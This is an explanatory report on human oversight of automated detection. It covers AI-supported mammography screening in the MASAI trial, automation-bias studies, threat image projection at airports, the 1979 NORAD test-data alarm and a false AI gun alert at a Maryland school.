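| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
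| No score | 2 | 306 | 0 | – |

Judged on workload alone, having a radiologist read the mammograms with the lowest scores is worthwhile only if finding a cancer is worth more than about 5,000 readings. Lång and colleagues would also keep a reader because the law and ethics of letting AI decide alone are unsettled. The table may make the AI look slightly better than it is, because it counts only cancers that somebody found, and mammograms with low scores had one reader, who knew the score was low.

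### More cancers found with fewer readings

The full results come from Hernström and colleagues and from the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
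| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

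Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They were the trial's main outcome because they would increase if a programme read fewer images and missed more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This interval narrowly rules out an increase above 20% but does not establish a decrease, although Allegretto reports a 12% decrease.

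The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening in the AI group therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the others may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught, which would make them a gain in time. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, meaning cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue, but the number of invasive cancers of the lowest grade increased from 67 to 100. The sensitivity figures do not settle the question, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

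338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Every extra cancer found, including any that were harmless, raises this figure. According to Allegretto, the researchers plan to follow the women through the next round.

It is also unclear which part of the procedure led radiologists to find the extra cancers. Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the scores, expecting them to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The marks may also have helped. Fewer examinations had a second reader than in the control group, so the routing itself is unlikely to explain the increase. The team is now running the AI on the control group's images to see how radiologists performed without it on high- and low-risk examinations.

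In the trial, mostly experienced radiologists at one centre read ordinary screening images from one make of X-ray machine. Nobody deliberately damaged any images. The results therefore cover any faults that occurred in routine work, which were probably few, but do not show what happens when a fault lowers the AI's score for a visible cancer.

Even undamaged images can get a misleading score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI model on past examinations. Of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer, the older version, 1.7, gave the top score to 45.0% and the newer one to 44.5%. Under the MASAI rule, the others, more than half, would have had a single reader. A second reader could have helped in only some of these cases, since Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers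 had already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

### Examinations without a score

The trial included one natural test of missing input, because the AI gave no score for 368 examinations (0.7%) in its group. The software failed in 342 of these. The other 26 appear to be from women whose images had to be retaken and whose new images the software randomly assigned to reading without AI.

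All 368 examinations without an AI score received standard care, meaning two radiologists read them. The total number of readings supports this. Counting one reading for each of the 53,043 women, a second for the 3,800 examinations that scored 10 and the 368 without a score, and two for each of the 2,023 consensus meetings gives 61,257, nine more than the published total. Subtracting figures in the safety analysis shows that radiologists recalled five of the 306 women without a score and found no cancers. At the average rate they would have found about two, so finding none is unremarkable.

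This is a good safe default, because a missing score did not count as a low one and the extra readings were only 0.6% of the total. The design would be harder to sustain if the software failed for everyone at once. AI-supported reading took about 1.15 readings per woman and standard reading about 2.07, so a programme that had reduced its staff to match would need 80% more readings. A mammogram can wait a few days, unlike a robotaxi at a dark junction. But during a long outage, managers may feel pressure to have only one radiologist read each mammogram, and they should decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

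### Twelve wrong suggestions

A wrong score is harder to handle than a missing one, because the radiologist sees it and may trust it. Lång and colleagues argue that the AI caused no harmful automation bias in MASAI, since the false-positive rate did not change. However, that rate covers only false alarms, not any cancers that readers missed by trusting a score that was too low. The later interval-cancer figures are more reassuring about missed cancers, but they average the rare wrong scores with many correct ones.

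Researchers have to plant wrong advice to isolate its effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

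| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced group got more than half of the 12 ratings wrong, and the least experienced group got about ten wrong. The least experienced group was also much more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

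A fall of 37 to 60 percentage points is too large to dismiss, but these figures overstate what would happen in a clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a usable product would produce, and a rating can be off by one category without changing what happens to the patient. The comparison is also between correct and wrong advice, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the images without advice.

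It also changes the rule for handing over a case. Suppose the reviewer in the first example now sees the machine's answer, and errs on 2% of cases when the machine is right but on 60% when it is wrong. Handing over then pays only if:

100p > 2 + 100 × [0.02 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p]

This raises the threshold from 5% to about 9.5%. If the machine has a 20% chance of error, an independent review saves 15, while a review by someone who has seen the machine's answer saves only 4.4. An operator who measures reviewers on cases where the machine was right will therefore overestimate the value of their reviews.

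### Cancers the software did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared each reader's performance with and without a commercial AI system, using real mistakes the system had made. Ten readers from the UK's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they read them again with AI prompts marking suspicious areas. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

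On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images (0.44, down from 0.47), which is consistent with searching less when nothing was marked. On the 14 normal mammograms with false prompts, the readers correctly cleared a median of 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it.

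The second result is odd if readers simply follow the AI. They may have recalled fewer women overall the second time, which would partly explain both this result and the fall in sensitivity. Prompts with low suspicion scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three prompts, scored at 10% to 35% suspicion. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. As Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the study was a pilot with one company's software, and its readers had little experience of working with AI.

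Experienced readers seem better at rejecting an AI's false alarms than at catching what it misses. They can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but nothing prompts them to look at a cancer the AI left unmarked. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with harmless features that the AI had marked as aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

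This makes damage that hides a tumour from the AI especially dangerous under a rule like MASAI's. After a falsely low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, without the AI's marks and with a score indicating that cancer is very unlikely. If the figures from Taib and colleagues applied here, that reader would catch 39 of 100 such cancers. Two independent readers without AI would catch about 92, though the real figure would be lower because readers tend to miss the same cancers. The damage might also make the tumour harder for people to see.

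### Recording the human reading first

One possible remedy is for radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 test of this by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, then with advice and heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

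The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it came first, and changed to the wrong answer in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came after their own reading. The order made almost no difference, though the second figure may understate the effect of the advice, because radiologists whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to change.

Recording the first reading can therefore help only if the record affects what happens next. A radiologist who can freely change it after seeing the AI's advice is nearly as open to the AI's influence as one who saw the advice first. A programme could instead let the first reading stand and send every disagreement with the AI to another radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that used a similar design. Two radiologists read each mammogram without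 seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the examination to a consensus conference even if neither of them had found anything. The AI could flag additional examinations but could not clear one that a radiologist had flagged, and the three readings together did better than the usual two. This design doesn't reduce the number of readings radiologists do. Using one radiologist and the AI does, and Hernström and colleagues cite two studies in which such combinations found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists did.

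The heatmaps in the Milan test roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. However, the heatmap session came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the third time, and only six radiologists took part, so the result needs repeating. By contrast, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* found that accuracy in reading X-ray images generally fell when participants saw a heatmap and rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. RSNA, the North American radiology society, reports that Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

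Programmes should also ask readers why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output gave mixed reasons, including that it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A reader who becomes surer for that reason has no new evidence from the image, so the programme should not treat the extra confidence as a second opinion.

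In an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice if its performance changes after an update to the AI or the X-ray machine. Hall quotes her advice that each hospital should regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients.

That set could include deliberately damaged images, which MASAI lacked. Testers could take old mammograms with known cancers, crop part of the breast, add noise or blur the area around the tumour, and keep an undamaged copy of each as a control. They would record the AI's score, how many readers the mammogram gets as a result, and whether a radiologist recalls the woman, asks for new images or clears her. Half of the radiologists should see the AI's output and half should not, to separate the damage's effect on people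 from the effect of the wrong score. The images can go into a separate test session, or into the normal worklist as airports do with false threats, provided that no test result can reach a patient's record. The most useful images are of cancers that score 10 when intact and 7 or less when damaged, because that drop removes both the second reader and the AI's marks.

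## False threats inserted into airport X-ray screening

At many airports, the X-ray machine at a checkpoint occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer, or screener, notices it. This technique, called threat image projection (TIP), is more than 25 years old. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes early American systems from three manufacturers. Many countries now require TIP. In the UK, a company reviews the test images for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

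### One inserted gun, step by step

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how TIP worked at a European airport:

1. The software selects a bag at random and places a stored image of a threat at a random position in its X-ray picture. Airports usually do this with 1–4% of bags, and this one did it with 2.9%.
2. The screener inspects the picture and presses a button if it seems to contain a prohibited item.
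3. The system immediately reveals whether it had inserted something. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the fictional item, because the bag may also contain a real threat. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
4. The system logs a hit or a miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

TIP shows whether screeners notice a knife in the middle of a shift, among real luggage, when almost every bag is harmless, whereas a classroom test shows only whether they can recognise one when they expect it. TIP doesn't test the hand search, and at this airport it did not measure false alarms. The system counted only total rejected bags, many of which contained nothing more serious than a large bottle of liquid.

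Measuring one screener's detection rate reliably also takes many insertions. A screener who detects 85% of inserted items in the long run could easily score anywhere from 69% to 100% on 20 of them, or from 78% to 92% on 100. At an insertion rate of 2.9%, a screener would see 100 insertions in about 3,450 bags.

Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a set of insertions has reliability r, a set k times as large has:

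reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year of the researchers' data, 93 insertions gave a reliability of 0.7, so twice as many would give 2 × 0.7 ÷ 1.7 = 0.82. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 insertions, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. The average hit rate had reached about 90%, so there was little difference between screeners to measure.

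### Why people miss rare items

Real weapons are so rare in luggage that screeners get little practice at finding them and little feedback. Well below 1% of bags at airports contain one, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Rarity itself also makes people more likely to miss an item, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. They varied only how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that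 found it in radiologists and US airport officers.

*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two likely reasons why people miss rare targets. They demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching too early. Eye-tracking in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second reason, since people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare.

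It makes some sense for screeners to demand stronger evidence when weapons are rare. Suppose a screener sees a shape that is ten times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in a harmless one. If half of all bags contain weapons, this bag has a 91% chance of containing one. If one in 100 does, the chance is 9%, and a screener who only wanted to be right as often as possible would let the bag through. An airport wants the screener to stop it anyway, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag. Inserting false threats into 2.9% of bags raises the chance that the shape is a threat, real or inserted, to about 23%, even when there are hardly any real weapons. This gives the screener more reason to press the button.

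The effect is difficult to counter in the laboratory. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people found more of the rare targets only with short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they received feedback. The bursts also caused more false alarms. Adding common targets of one kind did not help people find rare targets of another kind, so frequently inserting fictional guns may do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar weapon.

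### Whether insertions keep detection up

The best field evidence comes from Buser and colleagues, who analysed about 1.2 million insertions shown to 728 screeners at one airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The average hit rate rose over the four years, as one would expect if TIP helped. But all the screeners worked with TIP, so there was no comparison group, and training or recruitment may also have improved.

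The screeners may also have come to recognize the inserted objects. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures showing some 250 objects from four angles. An average screener saw about 690 insertions a year, so each object came up once or twice a year. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures annually, but an object could still become familiar over several years. Buser and colleagues could not separate the effect of this familiarity from the screeners' skill.

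They could, however, compare the scores with results from covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 such tests. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. This is good evidence that TIP measures a useful skill, but not that it creates the skill.

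A screener's score on inserted threats overstates how many real threats they would find, because covert tests were harder on average. Covert test results also depend heavily on which item is hidden and where. At this airport, a screener with a 90% chance of passing the easiest grade of covert test would have had about a 52% chance of passing the hardest.

Evidence from other fields is limited. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among mammograms did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each mammogram. This suggests that planted cases are no substitute for a second reader, though they could still help a single reader.

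### Test images that look artificial

TIP places threats at random positions, so a bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed belongings. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 inserted images from an airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible fault of this kind or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images where the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it was in a bag.

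Such images could teach screeners to look for software errors instead of weapons. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, estimated how much the faults help screeners find the items. A separate group of 83 screeners searched the 600 images, mixed with harmless ones. Items that seemed to pass through another object were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the item before noticing the fault. The miss rate for badly aligned items was about 6.5 percentage points lower. These items made up roughly one in six images, so removing the misalignment would raise the airport's overall miss rate by about 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

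This is a good reply to the claim that screeners mostly recognise bad editing. Easy bags distort the scores more than editing faults do. When the researchers left out images of bags with few or clearly visible contents, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the researchers recommend inserting threats into cluttered bags more often, which also makes editing faults rarer. Their estimates come from older single-view machines and may not apply to newer scanners that produce three-dimensional images.

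### Screeners working with detection software

Newer scanners have software that draws a frame around suspicious areas. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested how such software affects professional screeners. The simulated software looked only for explosives. It flagged 48 of 64 bombs (75%) and raised a false alarm on 7% of the other images. One group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, another saw them only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the picture, and a third saw both kinds.

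Screeners missed more knives when some frames pointed to the wrong place, a difference of about 8 percentage points between groups. The effect on guns, which are easier to spot, was smaller. A frame may draw attention away from the rest of the bag, or lead the screener to stop searching after dismissing the alarm. Software that looks for one type of threat can therefore make people worse at finding another.

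The screeners found a larger share of the bombs their software missed than experienced mammogram readers found of the cancers their AI missed. The screeners found 90–93% of all the bombs, depending on the group. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60–72% of the 16 bombs that the software had not flagged. The mammogram readers found only 39% of the cancers that their AI had missed.

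This result deserves some caution. Huegli and colleagues had no group without the software, so the study can't show whether screeners would have found more of those 16 bombs unaided. They also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates. A quarter of the images contained a threat, far more than at an airport. The software was wrong in 32 of its 80 alarms, which gave screeners good reason to check its work, and they may become less careful with more accurate software.

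Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners inspect the whole X-ray image but send every bag with an explosives alarm to a further search, even if they think the alarm is false. At a false-alarm rate of 7%, this means searching about 70 of every 1,000 harmless bags.

Some manufacturers want to reduce the screener's role instead. SecurityWorldMarket's *Smiths receives civil aviation approval for AI baggage screening* (2026) reports that a system that detects prohibited items has passed European certification, which it says clears the way for "alarm-only screening". If this means screeners see only flagged images, nobody will look for the items the software misses. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, such a rule would have let through all 16 unflagged bombs, compared with the four to six that each group missed on average. The certified system is a different product and may miss far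 fewer threats. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) says that standards for testing such software still need clarification.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* tested a similar rule for subway luggage, in which the software hid every image it considered safe. At 90% reliability, participants trusted this arrangement most. Their trust does not show that it was safe, because only six people contributed usable data at each reliability level and the main analysis of detection left this arrangement out. In June 2025, the Swiss research centre CASRA announced an eye-tracking study, *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis*, of how software that highlights guns and knives changes where screeners look, but it had not yet analysed the data.

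A drill that tests screeners and software together must insert the fictional threat before the software analyses the image. If the machine adds a fictional gun afterwards, the software cannot flag it, and screeners may learn that an unflagged gun is usually a test. Under alarm-only screening, where screeners see only flagged images, they would never see a gun added to an unflagged one. The inserted item must look real to both people and software, because software may react to editing traces that people cannot see.

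### How often to insert and when to tell staff

Airports use three kinds of live test, which suit different purposes:

| Test | What it measures | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional item projected into a passenger's bag | The screener's detection rate at work | Some images look artificial; false alarms are hard to measure |
| Prepared picture of a whole bag, with or without a threat | Detection and false alarms | Only works where the screener cannot see the real bags |
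| Auditor carrying a real item | The whole checkpoint, including hand searches | Costs more staff time, so there are few tests per screener |

Frequent insertions mainly take up staff time. If a checkpoint screens 10,000 bags a day and inserts threats into 2.9% of them, screeners must recheck about 290 bags. At ten seconds per recheck, that takes about 48 minutes. Even 2.9% is close to the 2% that laboratory studies treat as low prevalence. An operator who needs a stronger effect could try short bursts of test items with feedback, perhaps before a shift, and check whether false alarms increase. A drill that only measures performance can use a lower rate and collect results for longer.

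Test items should vary in difficulty and resemble the faults or threats that staff need to find. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest items when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Preparing pictures of bags in advance lets someone reject unrealistic ones before screeners see them. These pictures suit checked luggage, where the screener often works away from the bags, but at a passenger checkpoint the screener would see that the bag on the belt did not match the picture.

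Staff can know that tests happen, as they did at this airport, but they should not know which item is a test until they have responded. Immediate feedback then helps them learn and ends the test before anyone searches a passenger's bag for a gun that isn't there. However, this leaves later stages, such as the bag search, untested. A drill that includes those stages has to delay the feedback, so it needs a fixed point at which someone stops it.

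When threat image projection (TIP) reports that it inserted nothing, any weapon on the screen is real. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may wrongly take this message to mean that the bag is safe. Covert tests remind screeners that some threats are physical objects, which is one reason the researchers advise against replacing these tests with TIP.

### Test data in a missile warning system

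On 9 November 1979, test data showing a missile attack reached the live computers of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the system transmitted the data for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from when the data first appeared to be confident that no attack was under way.

American forces had already begun to respond. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Soviet leadership later complained to Washington, according to the National Security Archive, which published declassified documents on the incident.

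Accounts of the cause differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists says a technician loaded a training tape into an operational computer by mistake, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* cites routine testing on an overworked computer system. In both versions, a computer that handled real warnings processed the test as real, and people who did not know about it had to decide what to do.

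An inserted gun is easier to contain. It appears on one screen, and the machine that created it can remove it before anyone opens the bag. A drill that sends test cases through several systems needs stronger separation:

- Where possible, it should run on separate equipment. After the 1979 alarm, new procedures prevented training tapes from running on NORAD's main system.
- If the drill has to use the live system, every test item needs a label that software carries from stage to stage but hides from the staff under test. The last stage before a real action, such as calling the police or recalling a patient, should block labelled items.
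- Someone outside the test should know about it and be able to stop it. Operators should also check beforehand that the block works, using a harmless item.

The label can cause the opposite error if it ends up on a real case, because the system would then suppress a genuine alarm. TIP guards against this by making the screener inspect the bag again without the inserted image, when a real gun would still be visible. In a longer chain, a person should compare the blocked items with the list of planned tests and immediately release any that are not on it.

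Separating test data does not prevent every false alarm. Worn-out computer chips caused some of NORAD's other false warnings in 1979 and 1980. In November 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation when satellite data did not confirm any incoming missiles. That check worked because the test data had not affected the satellite data.

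## Wrong AI alerts that reached the police

A false alert from a system in live use is harder to take back than a test image. An airport's X-ray machine can remove a fictional gun from the screen before anyone opens the bag. On 20 October 2025, camera software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, wrongly reported a gun. Three officials cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came because somebody else had acted on the original message. In a slower case the same year, police arrested a woman in Tennessee after face-recognition software had wrongly linked her to crimes in North Dakota.

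### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a product that searches images from their cameras for guns. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* explains that the company's staff looked at the Kenwood image first, thought it showed a gun, and forwarded it to the school system with a short video and the camera's location. The school system's safety staff then had to validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it.

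Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting outside with friends after football practice. He said he had finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) is the source for most of the times below. The dispatch time comes from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

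| Time | Event | Minutes since the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review | – |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it | 0 |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police station | 11 |
| 7:21 pm | Police send officers (alleged) | 15 |
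| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives | 17 |

The school system drew up this timeline itself, but the plaintiffs in the lawsuit, who have no reason to favour the school system, describe the same sequence. Some accounts differ in detail. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the school system, the lawsuit and Omnilert. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* says the principal acted about 15 minutes after the alert, but the gap is 13 minutes by the official times.

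The officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the Doritos bag.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed that message only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

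The school system had received thousands of alerts since buying the software in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The lawsuit describes the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, but some may have correctly detected a gun that needed no response, such as a police officer's. If every alert had sent out a patrol car, more than 99% of the trips would have been unnecessary.

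The lawsuit also says the Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. If that rating is typical, it cannot mean a 90% chance of a real threat, because about nine in ten alerts would then have needed the police, and alerts rarely turn out to matter. Someone who doesn't know how rare real threats are could easily misread the rating as the chance of one.

The inspector general attributes the false alarm to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held something that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson instead blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. Testers need control images of people holding phones and keys at the same angle if the hand was the cause, and images of shiny packaging in different light if the bag was.

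The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. His grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the students had been white, which concerns the principal's decision rather than the software. Software that ignores race can still raise more false alarms for one group than another, for example if it handles some skin tones badly in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups, and neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR-2 News mentions such a comparison in its account of the findings.

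The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year. The school system said administrators were trained in person before the software went live, but investigators could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records.

The school system accepted the recommendations and said the findings matched its own review. It also said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. Its account of the principal's role had changed early on. A spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central safety staff.

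### What the students allege

On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three friends who had been with him filed a lawsuit in Baltimore County Circuit Court against the school board, the county, Omnilert, school officials and police officers. Their claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. No court has ruled on them.

According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, the three officials recognised the object as a snack bag, and an automatic notice of the cancellation went to everyone who had received the alert. More than ten minutes later, the principal allegedly opened the original alert, took a screenshot of Allen and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. At least six patrol cars arrived, and officers handcuffed and searched all four students. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* also reports an allegation that the officers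 had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns.

The students want damages and a court order that stops the school system from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. The school system and the police declined to comment to WMAR-2 News. Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It added that the safety staff had cancelled the alert and that everyone who received it had been notified.

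### Why a correct review did not stop the police

Days after the incident, the superintendent said a person has to verify a threat before police respond, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. But the alert went to the principal and ten police staff without first being verified. The school system says administrators other than the safety staff receive alerts only for awareness. It is odd to send them a picture of what looks like an armed student at their own school if they are not supposed to act on it.

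The cancellation, which arrived as a second text message, did not prevent anyone from acting on the first one either. The principal could still contact the resource officer, who could call the police station, apparently without anyone having to look up the alert's status. The school system notes that nobody took further action in Omnilert after the cancellation. The error continued by text message and telephone, where Omnilert could not stop it.

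The police could see the cancellation. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department, and the ten police recipients should also have received the notice. People in the department had the correct information for 17 minutes, but officers were still dispatched and drew their guns. Sending the notice to ten people in the department did not ensure that it reached the dispatcher. The students' lawyer asks why nobody passed it on. The recipients may have considered the matter closed and not known that a second report had come in by another route.

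The principal's doubt also seems to have been lost on the way to the police. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says her message stated that the object might not be a weapon. The first officer nevertheless came in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", and the officers approached the students as if the object were certainly a weapon.

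The inspector general says the principal failed to notice the cancellation, but the lawsuit accuses her of overriding it, WMAR-2 News reports. A more visible notice would help only if she overlooked it, while requiring the police station to check an alert's status before sending anyone would work in either case.

The number of recipients also affects the risk. Suppose a school system gets 4,000 false alerts a year, each alert goes to 15 people, and each of them has a one in 100,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. The expected number of unnecessary police responses is:

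4,000 × 15 ÷ 100,000 = 0.6 a year

That is one every 20 months, even though any single recipient almost never makes the mistake. With three recipients, it would be about one every eight years.

### A gun the cameras did not see

Raising fewer alerts would reduce mistakes like this one, but the system could then miss a real gun. Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, also used Omnilert. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot dead another student and himself in the school's cafeteria, and the system raised no alert. In Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*, the school district blames the position of the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive says that the gun was not visible and that the software did not fail to recognise it. The system did detect the guns of police officers who arrived afterwards.

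If that account is right, the gun in Nashville was a missing input because no camera had a usable view of it. There was no alert for anyone to suppress, and a more sensitive setting would not have helped. The district and the company both have an interest in this explanation, and Gizmodo does not mention an independent review of the footage. Either way, staff who rely on such a system should take the lack of an alert to mean only that no camera has picked up a gun, since one may still be present.

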